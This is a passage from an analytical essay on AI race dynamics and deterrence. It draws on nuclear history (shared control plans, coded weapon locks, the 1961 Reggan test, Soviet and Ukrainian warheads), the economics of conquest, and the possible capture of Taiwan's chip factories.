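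Sabotage could also start a war. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warn that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce it. This is a fair reply to critics who favour racing, but less so to those who prefer restraint without threats of sabotage.

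Rehman and colleagues also doubt that sabotage would deter much. They argue that a state loses about as much by stopping voluntarily as by having its project sabotaged, so it might as well go ahead and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that a state that went ahead would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that its rivals could escalate if it ignored the first attacks. So the threat of sabotage deters best when it carries some risk of a wider conflict, which also makes it dangerous.

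Computing power is also widely dispersed, especially in the United States, where several companies own many data centres. These companies can store copies of a model's weights in different places and spread some training across sites. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks that crippling American AI with physical attacks would take more than a few small strikes that killed hardly anyone. A hacker might ruin one training run without being identified, but China would probably need something close to open war to stop the whole American effort.

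Mueller adds that China may not want to stop the United States from reaching advanced AI first. Chinese leaders could prefer to let that happen and then put the technology to better use themselves. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company, and so feel less threatened.

Other RAND researchers prefer defence to threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Mazarr, favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), recommends that the United States make its AI industry better able to survive attacks, whatever the pace of progress. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, advise against some kinds of protection, because a rival that could no longer stop a project by sabotage might see the protection as preparation for domination.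 Which approach is safer depends largely on whether the rival expects the project to give its owner overwhelming power.

### Whether the winner could dominate

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. If not, governments have less reason to race or to attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford identifies the sabotage proposal's first premise as the claim that winning could lead to world domination. He and Oscar Delaney doubt that premise, partly because American and Chinese AI are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state whose AI had begun improving itself could quickly widen a small lead.

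Fearon, whose earlier work explains why power shifts cause wars, doubts that AI would shift power between nuclear states enough to cause war. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he points out that North Korea's nuclear weapons protect it from invasion by countries with vastly larger economies. To remove that protection, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs almost simultaneously, in an operation it could never fully rehearse. The defender could also use decoys to add targets. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop the defender from smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities.

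By this reasoning, the weapon in the earlier example can raise the rising country's chance of winning only so far, and the cost of war is well above the level at which peace becomes possible. Fearon's argument is fairly convincing on invasion and nuclear blackmail, but less so on the period when one side has a new capability and the other hasn't yet adapted. Fearon himself accepts that countermeasures could be costly and dangerous.

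Governments may also be more frightened than the facts warrant. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is stronger. Even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make them quick to attack in a crisis. Mueller therefore advises whichever country is ahead not to exaggerate what AI will do for its armed forces. AI companies, however, have an incentive to exaggerate, because such predictions attract investors.

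Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, argues that the uncertain period before advanced AI arrives is the most dangerous, and that moving through it quickly and openly might be safer. Debs and Monteiro's theory supports openness more than speed, because a fast project leaves rivals less time to check their suspicions.

### Sharing the prize

A state might stop racing if it knew it would share in the result. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) proposes research on AI systems that several parties could control jointly, partly to reduce the pressure to race. If the partners get equal shares whoever finishes first, none gains by hurrying. Joint control could also prevent one reckless partner from using the system alone.

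A share is worth having only if the other partners can't take it away. An AI system could require every partner's approval for important actions, as some American missiles stationed in Britain around 1960 required both a British and an American officer to turn a key. But this requirement controls only the use of that particular system. A partner that can copy the weights and remove the requirement could use the copy without the others, so the partners also need to control copying.

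In March 1946 a US government committee under Dean Acheson, with advisers led by David Lilienthal, published a plan for a kind of shared control, in which an international authority would own or manage the world's uranium mines and the most dangerous atomic plants. The advisers thought inspectors alone couldn't prevent cheating if countries ran such plants themselves. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would be warned and would still have the plants on theirs.

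Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version at the United Nations on 14 June. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

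The dispute over timing was an example of the commitment problem Fearon later described. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its programme while the United States still had bombs and could decide to keep them. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building bombs. Neither country could make a binding promise about what it would do in the meantime.

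Better timing might not have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, his spies had already supplied much of the design, and he would probably have refused foreign inspectors under any schedule. The failure suggests that sharing control is harder once one side has the weapon and the other expects to have it soon, but it doesn't prove that sharing is impossible.

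### Civilian help in exchange for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, offered a more limited exchange that shared some benefits of nuclear technology but not control of the bomb. States without nuclear weapons promised not to get them and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons but promised to work towards disarmament.

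Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager study this kind of exchange in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the agency that carries out the inspections. In their model, a country that leads in a dangerous technology can share knowledge with a follower to discourage it from racing. But what the follower learns from civilian work may also help it build the weapon.

Suppose a bomb is worth 100 to a country, a programme to build it costs 20, and the chance of success is 30%. The programme's expected value is then 10 (30% of 100, minus 20). An offer of civilian reactors worth 15 is better than that, but the country could accept the reactors and still try to build the bomb, though it would lose both if inspectors caught it.

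The more useful civilian help is for building a weapon, the better inspection has to be. Inspectors need to catch about 22% of cheats to make cheating unprofitable if the reactors don't help with the bomb, and about 46% if the reactors and the training that comes with them raise the chance of building one to 50%.

The treaty's record is mixed but better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. But India, which never joined, carried out its first nuclear test in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

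Researchers disagree about the effect of civilian help. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received it were more likely to start weapons programmes, while Nicholas Miller concluded in 2017 that nuclear energy programmes rarely led to weapons. Much of the restraint also came from American protection of Germany and Japan, and from heavy American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons work. The exchange probably helped, but relying on it alone would be unwise in AI, where leading countries might offer less protection and find it harder to threaten a cut-off.

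### When civilian and military work look the same

Battleships were relatively easy to limit by treaty in the 1920s because anyone in a harbour could count them. Nuclear inspectors have a harder job because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But power stations usually need uranium enriched to no more than about 5%, and bombs generally use about 90%, so inspectors can tell the difference by testing a sample.

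Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) explains why some technologies are harder to inspect than others. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to examine the technology more closely. If the technology is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, a closer look reveals more secrets. Governments then have to choose between inspections too weak to catch cheating and inspections that could help an enemy. Agreements are most likely to succeed when military uses are easy to recognise and separate from the rest of the economy.

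In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the "dead zone", where it fails both tests. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for instance by using distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to valuable markets. This would help governments identify what they were regulating, but a state that wanted a secret military system would have an obvious reason to omit the identifying features.

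Katzke and Futerman agree that governments can't inspect AI in general, but think a superintelligence project would be an exception. At present, such a project would need the largest data centres, which rivals can see, and an unfinished superintelligence wouldn't yet be part of the economy. They concede that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips.

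So a limit on the size of training runs looks easier to check than a limit on what the models are for. Miles Brundage, also in the collection, suggests that a country could account for how it used most of its advanced chips, which would leave fewer for a secret project. Such accounting is possible because each chip can do only so many calculations a second. But a country can also rent computers abroad, and better algorithms would let a secret project do more with any chips left unaccounted for.

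A jointly run project would avoid some of these difficulties because each partner's engineers could watch the work from inside, but they would also learn how to do the work without their partners.

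## Whether a captured nuclear weapon can be used

In 1946, the advisers who wanted an international authority to run the world's atomic plants expected that a country might one day seize the plants on its soil. A country or rebel group that seizes a finished bomb seems better placed because the bomb is already built, but the captor may still need a code to arm it, an aircraft or missile to carry it, data on the target, and technicians to maintain it. Different people can control each of these, sometimes in different countries.

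*Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) collects histories of several close calls. In its chapter on the Soviet Union, the former diplomat Nikolai Sokov distinguishes losing physical control, as when rebels capture a warhead, from losing control over use, as when a leader can no longer give or prevent the order to fire. Either can happen without the other. In a coup, for example, the power to launch the weapons may change hands even if they never leave their bunkers.

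### Locks for weapons in Europe

In 1960 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy looked into how the armed forces protected American nuclear weapons in Europe and found that the protection amounted to a single 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. American officials worried that mutinous officers in an allied country such as West Germany or Turkey might take the weapons, and that Soviet troops might capture the weapons near the border in the first days of a war.

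In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for all American nuclear weapons in Europe. Higher authorities keep the codes away from the weapons. The first locks were mechanical, like the combination lock on a safe. Engineers later built electronic locks into the weapons themselves, and some of these disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts, so that it has to go back to a factory.

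The American armed forces resisted the locks for years because they feared losing their independence and thought a lock might fail in a crisis. But the locks limited what a captor could do with a weapon. They also let the United States spread its weapons over more sites in Europe, which made the weapons harder to destroy in one attack.

The United States also wanted other countries to lock their weapons, since a rogue Soviet officer could have started a war as easily as a rogue American one. It offered the technology to the Soviet Union in 1971. It helped France more discreetly, by having French scientists describe their work and telling them when they were on the wrong track. When China asked for help in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because the answers would have revealed too much about American warheads. Pakistan was wary of American locks because they might contain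 a hidden switch, a concern familiar to buyers of foreign satellites and aircraft.

### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when properly ordered and never otherwise, and these two requirements conflict. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" problem. To make sure that its weapons survive an attack and can answer it, an owner should spread them out, move them around and give commanders permission in advance to fire. To prevent theft and unauthorised use, it should keep them in one place and withhold the codes. According to Bruno Tertrais's summary in Sokolski and Tertrais, Feaver holds that owners tend to err on the side of "always".

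Commanders distrust codes more than locks because losing a code can disable a whole force at once. A force of 1,000 weapons loses only ten if one lock in a hundred jams, but it may lose all 1,000 if the enemy kills the few people who know the code. This may be why the US Strategic Air Command reportedly used launch procedures until 1977 that bypassed the normal coding for its long-range missiles. Britain also accepted weak locks. Its air force armed one type of bomb, in service until 1998, by turning a bicycle lock key.

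Leaders also lose codes by accident. In 1981, the new French president, François Mitterrand, left his at home in the previous day's suit. Bill Clinton mislaid his authentication card around 2000, and nobody noticed for several months.

### A bomb in the Sahara

France was preparing its fourth nuclear test, at Reggan in the Algerian Sahara, when four generals seized Algiers on the night of 21 April 1961. They wanted to stop President de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. On 25 April, the scientists at Reggan set off the device while the revolt was apparently still under way.

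Donald Brennan, in a short 1968 article, and later Leonard Spector described a narrow escape in which France exploded its bomb to keep it from the rebels. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism expert, repeated the story until former French intelligence officials persuaded him that it had never happened. Pierre Messmer, the defence minister at the time, said that he had simply kept to the planned date.

Tertrais's reconstruction of the events, in Sokolski and Tertrais, differs somewhat from all the other accounts. According to a document from France's atomic energy commission, an order of 30 March had allowed a test from 24 April onwards, but the date was later moved to 1 May because the device wasn't ready. After the coup began, the French government told the test team at Reggan to go ahead as soon as possible. Meanwhile, General Maurice Challe, the leader of the revolt, asked the commander of the tests,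 General Jean Thiry, to hold off and keep the bomb for the rebels. Thiry gave him a vague answer and hesitated for about a day.

The test also appears to have been rushed. It went ahead in a sandstorm and yielded about one kiloton, when the scientists had expected between 6 and 18. One account attributes the low yield to unfinished preparations and another to the weather, either of which would normally have been a reason to wait.

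Three men who had been close to de Gaulle said he hurried the test to show that he was still in charge. Tertrais finds this more likely than a fear of capture, because a frightened president would have had the device destroyed at once instead of letting the scientists wait for good measuring conditions at dawn. People at the base were more worried about theft. They doubted the loyalty of some armoured units that had come for an exercise, and by one account they sent out an empty convoy under heavy guard while an engineer drove the bomb's core to the test tower in his small Citroën. Much of this rests on what participants remembered decades later, but the documents support the change of date.

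The rebels could hardly have used the bomb. It was an experimental device not designed for transport, and the equipment needed to finish assembling and detonate it was in the test tower, some 50 kilometres from the stores. They also had little reason to detonate it in a territory they wanted to keep.

The earlier seizure calculation (the chance of being able to use the prize, times its value, minus the losses from taking it) gives a similar answer. Suppose a usable bomb was worth 100 and the rebels had a 5% chance of making this one work. Taking Reggan by force would have meant flying perhaps 1,000 to 1,500 men about 1,000 miles south, when the generals needed their six or so reliable regiments to hold the coastal cities. If the raid meant a loss of 20, its value was 5 − 20 = −15. Challe tried a telephone call instead, which took almost no resources.

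But the engineers at Reggan feared blackmail more than an explosion. If the news that the rebels had the bomb was worth 25 to them, whether or not the bomb worked, the raid would have been worth 10.

### China's warheads in the Cultural Revolution

In 1966 Mao Zedong called on young radicals, the Red Guards, to attack officials he accused of betraying the revolution. Scientists at China's main nuclear weapons factory, in Qinghai province, split into rival factions that September. Over the following winter a group led by Mao's nephew tried to occupy nuclear facilities, and the military commander in Xinjiang threatened to take over the test site there unless Mao restrained the Red Guards.

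In the chapter on China in Sokolski and Tertrais, Mark Stokes describes a protection against seizure that didn't depend on codes. A special organisation called 22 Base looked after the warheads, and the missile forces had no control over them in peacetime. A faction would therefore have had to capture both warheads and missiles to launch a nuclear attack with them. This separation offered little reassurance in October 1966, when the missile forces launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead across populated parts of western China. To some people it looked like an unauthorised test. Nie Rongzhen, who ran the nuclear programme, later wrote that the results of a failure would have been "too ghastly to contemplate".

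In February 1967 troops in Qinghai killed 169 civilians while retaking a newspaper office from the Red Guards. On 5 March Premier Zhou Enlai approved martial law in the province, and the army took control of the weapons factory. By 1969 officers had begun to move the central warhead store to a remote part of the Qinling mountains. Stokes thinks the turmoil in Qinghai may have been one reason for the move. But planners had considered the new site as early as 1958, and in 1969 China also feared a Soviet attack.

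The central store made the warheads harder to steal but less ready for use. An enemy might be able to destroy many of them in one strike, and the army had to send warheads to its missile bases by road and rail, where they were more exposed to theft and accidents. For decades, China seems to have put preventing accidental or unauthorized use ahead of ensuring that it could always use the weapons when ordered. In 2024, however, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China might have begun to keep a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime.

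### Weapons leaving the Soviet republics

The Soviet Union kept short-range nuclear weapons in many of its republics. In January 1990, during an uprising in Baku, the capital of Azerbaijan, nationalists apparently tried to seize some of these weapons. A participant told Sokov, on condition of anonymity, that bombers were about to fly the weapons out when a crowd of civilians blocked the runway and word came that armed men were on their way. One captain fired his aircraft's cannon into the concrete ahead of the crowd until the people scattered, and the bombers took off. A second source confirmed the outline of his account. Other reports of attacks that month may describe the same incident or different ones.

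The nationalists might have been able to use the weapons they took. *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025) cites a Russian general who said that his country's nuclear forces did not all have coded locks until 1993. Polina Sinovets infers that the short-range weapons probably lacked them, or at least that Russian officers couldn't be sure they had them.

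The Soviet government responded by removing the weapons. By about the spring of 1991 it had moved its short-range weapons out of every republic except Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Once they were in Russian stores, whether they had locks no longer mattered much. But the army moved them so hurriedly that its records became less reliable, and more withdrawals in 1992 made the records worse. Alexander Lebed, a former Russian security chief, claimed in 1997 that dozens of portable bombs were missing. The head of the commission he had set up said in 2004 that it had finally matched the records to the weapons.

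In August 1991, President Gorbachev lost control of the power to launch when officials who wanted to save the Soviet Union held him at his holiday home, cut his telephone lines and took his portable launch console. He didn't get it back for about 73 hours. According to Sokov, this left the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, who had their own consoles, able to order a launch if the warning system reported an attack. It is unclear whether they could have done so without such a report. Locks on the weapons would not have helped, because the plotters held the offices with the authority to unlock them.

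### Ukraine's inheritance

When the Soviet Union ceased to exist in December 1991, Ukraine had more nuclear weapons on its soil than China, France and Britain put together, as Lawfare's *Ukraine's Nuclear Moment* notes. Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017), in *Interpreting the Bomb*, give this breakdown:

| Weapons in Ukraine, 1991 | Warheads |
|---|---|
| 130 SS-19 long-range missiles, six warheads each | 780 |
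| 46 SS-24 long-range missiles, ten warheads each | 460 |
| Cruise missiles for 44 bombers | 1,068 |
| Short-range weapons | 2,883 |

That makes almost 5,200. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the later negotiations, puts the total at more than 4,500, including about 1,900 long-range warheads.

The codes were in Moscow. President Yeltsin of Russia and Marshal Shaposhnikov, who commanded the joint forces of the former republics, held the power to order a launch. Yeltsin was supposed to consult the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan first, over a special telephone, but he allegedly signed a secret decree that let him skip this in an emergency.

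Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, wanted at least to be able to stop a launch from his own territory. He asked specialists for a "blocking button", but this wasn't feasible. According to the historian Mariana Budjeryn, his veto then depended on whether the general in charge of the missiles would call him before obeying Moscow. Ukrainian officials, however, told American diplomats that no missile would leave Ukraine unless Kravchuk also gave an order.

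Accounts also differ on who guarded the warheads. Sokov writes that the crews of two warhead stores swore loyalty to Ukraine in May 1992 and that the other crews had done so by the end of 1993. Retired Russian officers told Pifer that only Ukrainians had held the stored warheads. Budjeryn thinks that a directorate in Moscow still controlled the stores and that senior missile commanders did not take the oath until February 1994. By all of these accounts, Ukraine eventually had physical custody of at least some warheads but could not fire them.

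In late 1991 Ukraine's new general staff studied whether the country could take over the nuclear weapons on its territory and use them to deter Russia. It concluded that taking control was possible in principle, but the long-range missiles couldn't hit targets closer than the Urals, which ruled out Moscow. They were also all aimed at the United States, and retargeting them would have required the whole command system and new target data. The cruise missiles could fly shorter distances, but Moscow had reportedly ordered the removal of their flight data before the crews changed sides. The study advised against trying, because Ukraine would also have had to learn to maintain the warheads and eventually make new ones.

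### What the warheads bought

In 1990, while still a Soviet republic, Ukraine declared that it would not have nuclear weapons, partly because of the Chernobyl disaster and partly from a belief that a country with Soviet missiles on its soil would never be free of Moscow. After independence, its leaders grew less willing to give the weapons up without getting something in return. Budjeryn's *Inheriting the Bomb* describes how Ukraine, unlike Belarus and Kazakhstan, demanded recognition as a lawful heir to the Soviet Union.

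Ukraine gained little from the short-range weapons. President Kravchuk halted their removal in February 1992, and Russian officials threatened to destroy the remaining ones where they stood. The removal resumed under an agreement that let Ukrainians check each warhead, and the weapons were gone by May.

Ukraine then insisted on a say in what happened to the long-range weapons. According to Pifer, the Americans had to satisfy it on four points: its security once the weapons were gone, the value of the uranium in the warheads, the cost of dismantling the missiles and bombers, and where and how they would be dismantled. After talks between Ukraine and Russia broke down in September 1993, the United States joined the negotiations. In November Ukraine's parliament approved an arms reduction treaty, but with so many conditions that the United States and Russia both refused to accept the ratification.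 Pifer wondered whether the government and parliament were playing good cop and bad cop, but when he asked a former Ukrainian official, the official avoided answering.

Under the agreement of January 1994, Russia supplied fuel for Ukraine's power stations in exchange for the uranium, and the United States paid for the dismantling. At a summit in Budapest that December, Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect Ukraine's "existing borders" and not to threaten or use force against it (Giacomo 2022, *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*). These assurances did not commit anyone to defend Ukraine. The last warheads left in June 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

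Ukraine could not fire these weapons, but they still gave it considerable bargaining power. Preventing any new nuclear state was a very high priority for the United States, so it had reason to offer Ukraine something in return for removing even a modest chance that Ukraine would gain control of them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty limited how much Ukraine could get. Budjeryn argues that the treaty was "too comprehensive a regime" for a new state under heavy pressure to challenge, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb*. Some members of Ukraine's parliament wanted their country to be a temporary nuclear power, but the treaty had no such category.

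### Whether Ukraine could have had a deterrent

Many people now think Ukraine made a mistake by giving up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) cites unnamed Western analysts who believed Ukraine could have gained full control of the weapons within 12 to 18 months. According to Sokov, Russian missile experts thought nine months would be enough.

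Pifer replies that Ukraine could not have sustained a deterrent. It lacked much of the required industry and would have needed either Russian help, which was extremely unlikely, or heavy investment during an economic collapse. It would also have lost Western aid, cheap loans and its new partnerships with the United States and NATO.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Ukraine might have got some weapons working by 1993 and still been unable to keep them reliable until 2014. Russia would also have had up to 18 months to act before the weapons could deter it. On Fearon's account, this kind of shift in power gives a neighbour a reason to attack early.

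Ukraine already had the weapons, so F in the seizure calculation becomes the burden of keeping them, including isolation, new factories and the risk of a Russian attack. Suppose F is 60, which is again an invented number.

| Assumption | Chance of a usable deterrent | Value of a deterrent | Worth of keeping the weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine could not have sustained it | 10% | 100 | −50 |
| Ukraine could have gained control | 80% | 100 | 20 |
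| Ukraine could have gained control, but saw little threat | 80% | 50 | −20 |

The last row is probably closest to how Ukraine's leaders saw the choice. Sinovets and Budjeryn find that many of them were wary of Russia but hardly discussed the weapons as a way to deter it. Pifer adds that the most outspoken supporter of keeping the weapons seemed more interested in deterring the United States. The wars since 2014 have made a deterrent look far more valuable than it did then, but they haven't changed the odds that Ukraine could have built one. Even in the second row, giving up the weapons was the better choice if the fuel, money and promises were worth more than 20, as they may have seemed to be in 1994.

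Ordinary Ukrainians may have been keener on nuclear status. Euromaidan Press cites a 1993 poll in which 45% wanted it and 35% wanted disarmament, but Sinovets and Budjeryn report that support for it never rose above 33% before 2014. The pollsters may have asked different questions.

### What a captor gains from a locked weapon

A lock protects only against a weapon's use. A captor can still study the weapon, recover its uranium or plutonium, or frighten people with it. Ukraine openly sold its uranium back. A thief with a workshop would find it much harder to turn the material into a bomb, but would still have skipped the most difficult step, producing the material.

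It may be easier to steal nuclear material elsewhere than to extract it from a captured weapon. In 1992 a worker at a plant near Moscow took about 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium over five months, far less than a bomb needs, and the police found it by accident when they arrested his friends. Designs can also spread without anyone capturing a weapon. The network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan copied three warhead designs and gave at least one of them to Libya. A design can't be fitted with a coded lock as a weapon can, and a copied AI model has no equivalent lock either.

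The fear of seizure can also make owners behave more dangerously. The French test of 1961 was partly an example of this, and Spector describes a Chinese test that performed poorly in December 1967 as another hasty detonation at a site contested by rival factions. Both bombs were set off at test sites, but a commander in West Germany who feared that approaching Soviet tanks would capture his nuclear weapons might have wanted to fire them at the tanks first.

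Other owners scatter their weapons or keep them moving. After American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011, the *Atlantic* reported that Pakistan feared the United States would try to seize its nuclear weapons and so was moving them more often, sometimes in ordinary vans with little protection. Pakistan denied this. If the report was right, moving the weapons made them harder for American troops to find but easier for a terrorist group to steal.

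Locks reduce both dangers, because an owner that trusts them has less to fear from a captor and so less reason to fire early or hide its weapons in vans. But locks work only while the codes are kept away from the weapons. The American commander in West Germany could not have fired without codes from his superiors, who would have had to send them before the fighting reached him. After that, anyone who captured both the weapon and its code could have used it.

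## Capturing chip factories and stealing AI models

Anyone who captures a locked nuclear weapon needs a code that somebody else holds to use it. A modern factory has no such lock, but it needs parts, chemicals, software and trained staff that a conqueror may not be able to get. Political scientists have argued since the 1990s about how much of a rich country's wealth an invader can use. An AI model differs from a factory because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place.

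### Whether conquering a rich country pays

By the 1990s many scholars thought that conquering an industrial country had become unprofitable, because its people would strike, sabotage and rebel. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) tested this idea on the German occupations of the two world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, the Japanese empire and Soviet-dominated eastern Europe. He found that ruthless invaders could suppress opposition and compel the defeated society to work for them.

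France under the Nazis is a striking case. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, give the payments that the French government made to Germany:

| Year | Payments as a share of French output |
|---|---|
| 1940 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 55.5% |
| 1944 | 27.9% |

The occupation covered only part of 1940 and 1944, and the output figures leave out a large black market, so the true shares were lower. Liberman estimates that France supplied about half of the income Germany extracted from occupied western Europe, although rates of exploitation were even higher in the Netherlands, Belgium and Norway.

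After some early looting, the Germans mainly bought French goods. Occhino and colleagues quote a French finance official who wrote that the Germans had always paid properly, but with money they had stolen from the French. Germany charged France 400 million francs a day for the occupation, far more than it cost, and fixed an exchange rate that overvalued the mark by half or more. The French government raised the money for these payments through taxes, borrowing and money creation, in roughly equal parts.

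Scherner and White report in *Paying for Hitler's War* that funds from abroad covered between a quarter and a third of Germany's war costs. But Germany's control over the countries it occupied had limits. In the Netherlands, clandestine production came to about 20 to 25% of farm output.

Liberman estimates that a resentful conquered country is worth about half as much economically as a committed ally, according to Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you* (1996). If an ally would put 40% of its output into a war, a conquered country of the same size might yield 20%. The reviewer, Alex Danchev, thinks Liberman defines profit too narrowly by leaving out the enemies that conquest creates. Liberman accepts that those enemies make most expansion dangerous and unprofitable. Germany, for example, collected a huge income from France but lost the war.

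Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, doubts that the cases are typical. They include only countries that were conquered, which leaves out the peoples who resisted most successfully. Britain might have been much harder to exploit than France. The only case after 1945 is the weakest, because the Soviet Union subsidised its eastern European allies, by an estimated $17 billion a year as late as 1988.

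His main argument is that production has come to depend more on skill. The most valuable workers are often the ones who can most easily leave, and machines lose much of their value without people trained to run them. Investors avoid a conquered country because the conqueror may confiscate what they build. It is also harder for an overseer to tell whether an engineer is really working on a hard problem than whether a labourer is digging, and close supervision tends to discourage new ideas.

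Companies have also spread their production across borders. An invader of a car-making country could once have captured nearly everything it needed to build a car, but now it might get only a factory that makes transmissions. The foreign company that used to buy the transmissions would look for a safer supplier and stop investing in the factory, which would soon be out of date. Brooks admits that none of his arguments is decisive alone. They are also deductions that he could not test, because no advanced economy had recently been conquered.

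### Taiwan's chip factories

By the usual estimate, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, including most of those used to train AI models. China claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force. If China captured TSMC's factories intact, it would have the buildings, machines and half-finished chips, along with however many of the company's tens of thousands of employees had stayed.

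A captured factory would still need equipment, materials and designs from abroad. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns on chips, which need regular servicing and spare parts. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals, and American companies supply other machines and the design software. Customers such as Nvidia and Apple provide the designs. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would make the factories inoperable because they depend on a constant connection with Europe, Japan and the United States.

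Skilled workers are especially hard to supervise in a chip factory. Suppose a chip goes through 1,000 steps, any of which can ruin it. If each step succeeds 99.99% of the time, about 90% of the chips work, but at 99.9%, only about 37% do. Engineers could cause such a drop deliberately, to obstruct the occupier, or simply because they were frightened and tired, and an overseer would struggle to tell which.

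In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan, and that ASML had reassured Dutch officials about this. Neither company would comment. Like the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, a remote shutdown would stop a captor from using a machine but not from taking it apart to learn how it works. China could use that knowledge to build its own machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers, but that the machine had not yet produced working chips.

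TSMC's older factories would be easier for China to run because they don't use EUV machines. The Chinese chip maker SMIC has years of experience with similar equipment, and some of its senior engineers once worked for TSMC. Chinese managers would also understand the work far better than most occupiers understand what they have captured.

Brooks expects a conqueror's foreign customers to find other suppliers, but the most advanced chips have hardly any other suppliers. He acknowledges that a conqueror who controls an important stage of production can charge a high price until customers find another source. After a ceasefire, companies worldwide would want TSMC's factories running again, and some would press their governments to let parts through. China's chance of using the factories might therefore be close to zero in the first months and rise later.

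### The broken-nest proposal

*Broken Nest: Deterring China from Invading Taiwan* (2021), an article by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris in the US Army War College's journal, proposed that Taiwan and the United States threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. If the threat were carried out, China would be unable to capture the factories, and its manufacturers, which use Taiwanese chips, would suffer for years. Because China might doubt that Taiwan's leaders would wreck their own most important industry, the article suggested a mechanism that would destroy the factories automatically once an invasion was confirmed.

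Threatening to destroy the factories can remove only what China expects to gain from them. Suppose working factories are worth 100 to China and it thinks it has a 30% chance of eventually running them. If they are certain to be destroyed, invading is worth 30 less. If China values Taiwan at 200 for other reasons and expects to lose 150 in the war, invading is worth 80 without the threat and 50 with it, so the threat doesn't change China's decision. If China expects to lose 220, the threat lowers the value of invading from 10 to −20 and prevents the invasion.

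China has reasons for wanting Taiwan other than its chip factories, since it has claimed the island since 1949 and TSMC was founded only in 1987. Some Chinese writers have nevertheless treated the factories as a prize. In a 2022 speech, Chen Wenling, an economist at a government-backed research centre, said that China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions on it as severe as those on Russia. One economist's speech is weak evidence of what China's leaders want.

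China could also gain from the destruction itself, because the United States and its allies depend on Taiwan for the chips in their AI data centres. The next table continues the example in which the war costs 220 and China is sure it will never run the factories.

| Assumptions, each added to those above it | Worth of invading |
|---|---|
| Taiwan is worth 200 for other reasons | −20 |
| Its rivals' loss of chips is worth 40 to China | 20 |
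| China loses 30 from its own shortage of chips | −10 |
| Export controls have already reduced that loss to 10 | 10 |

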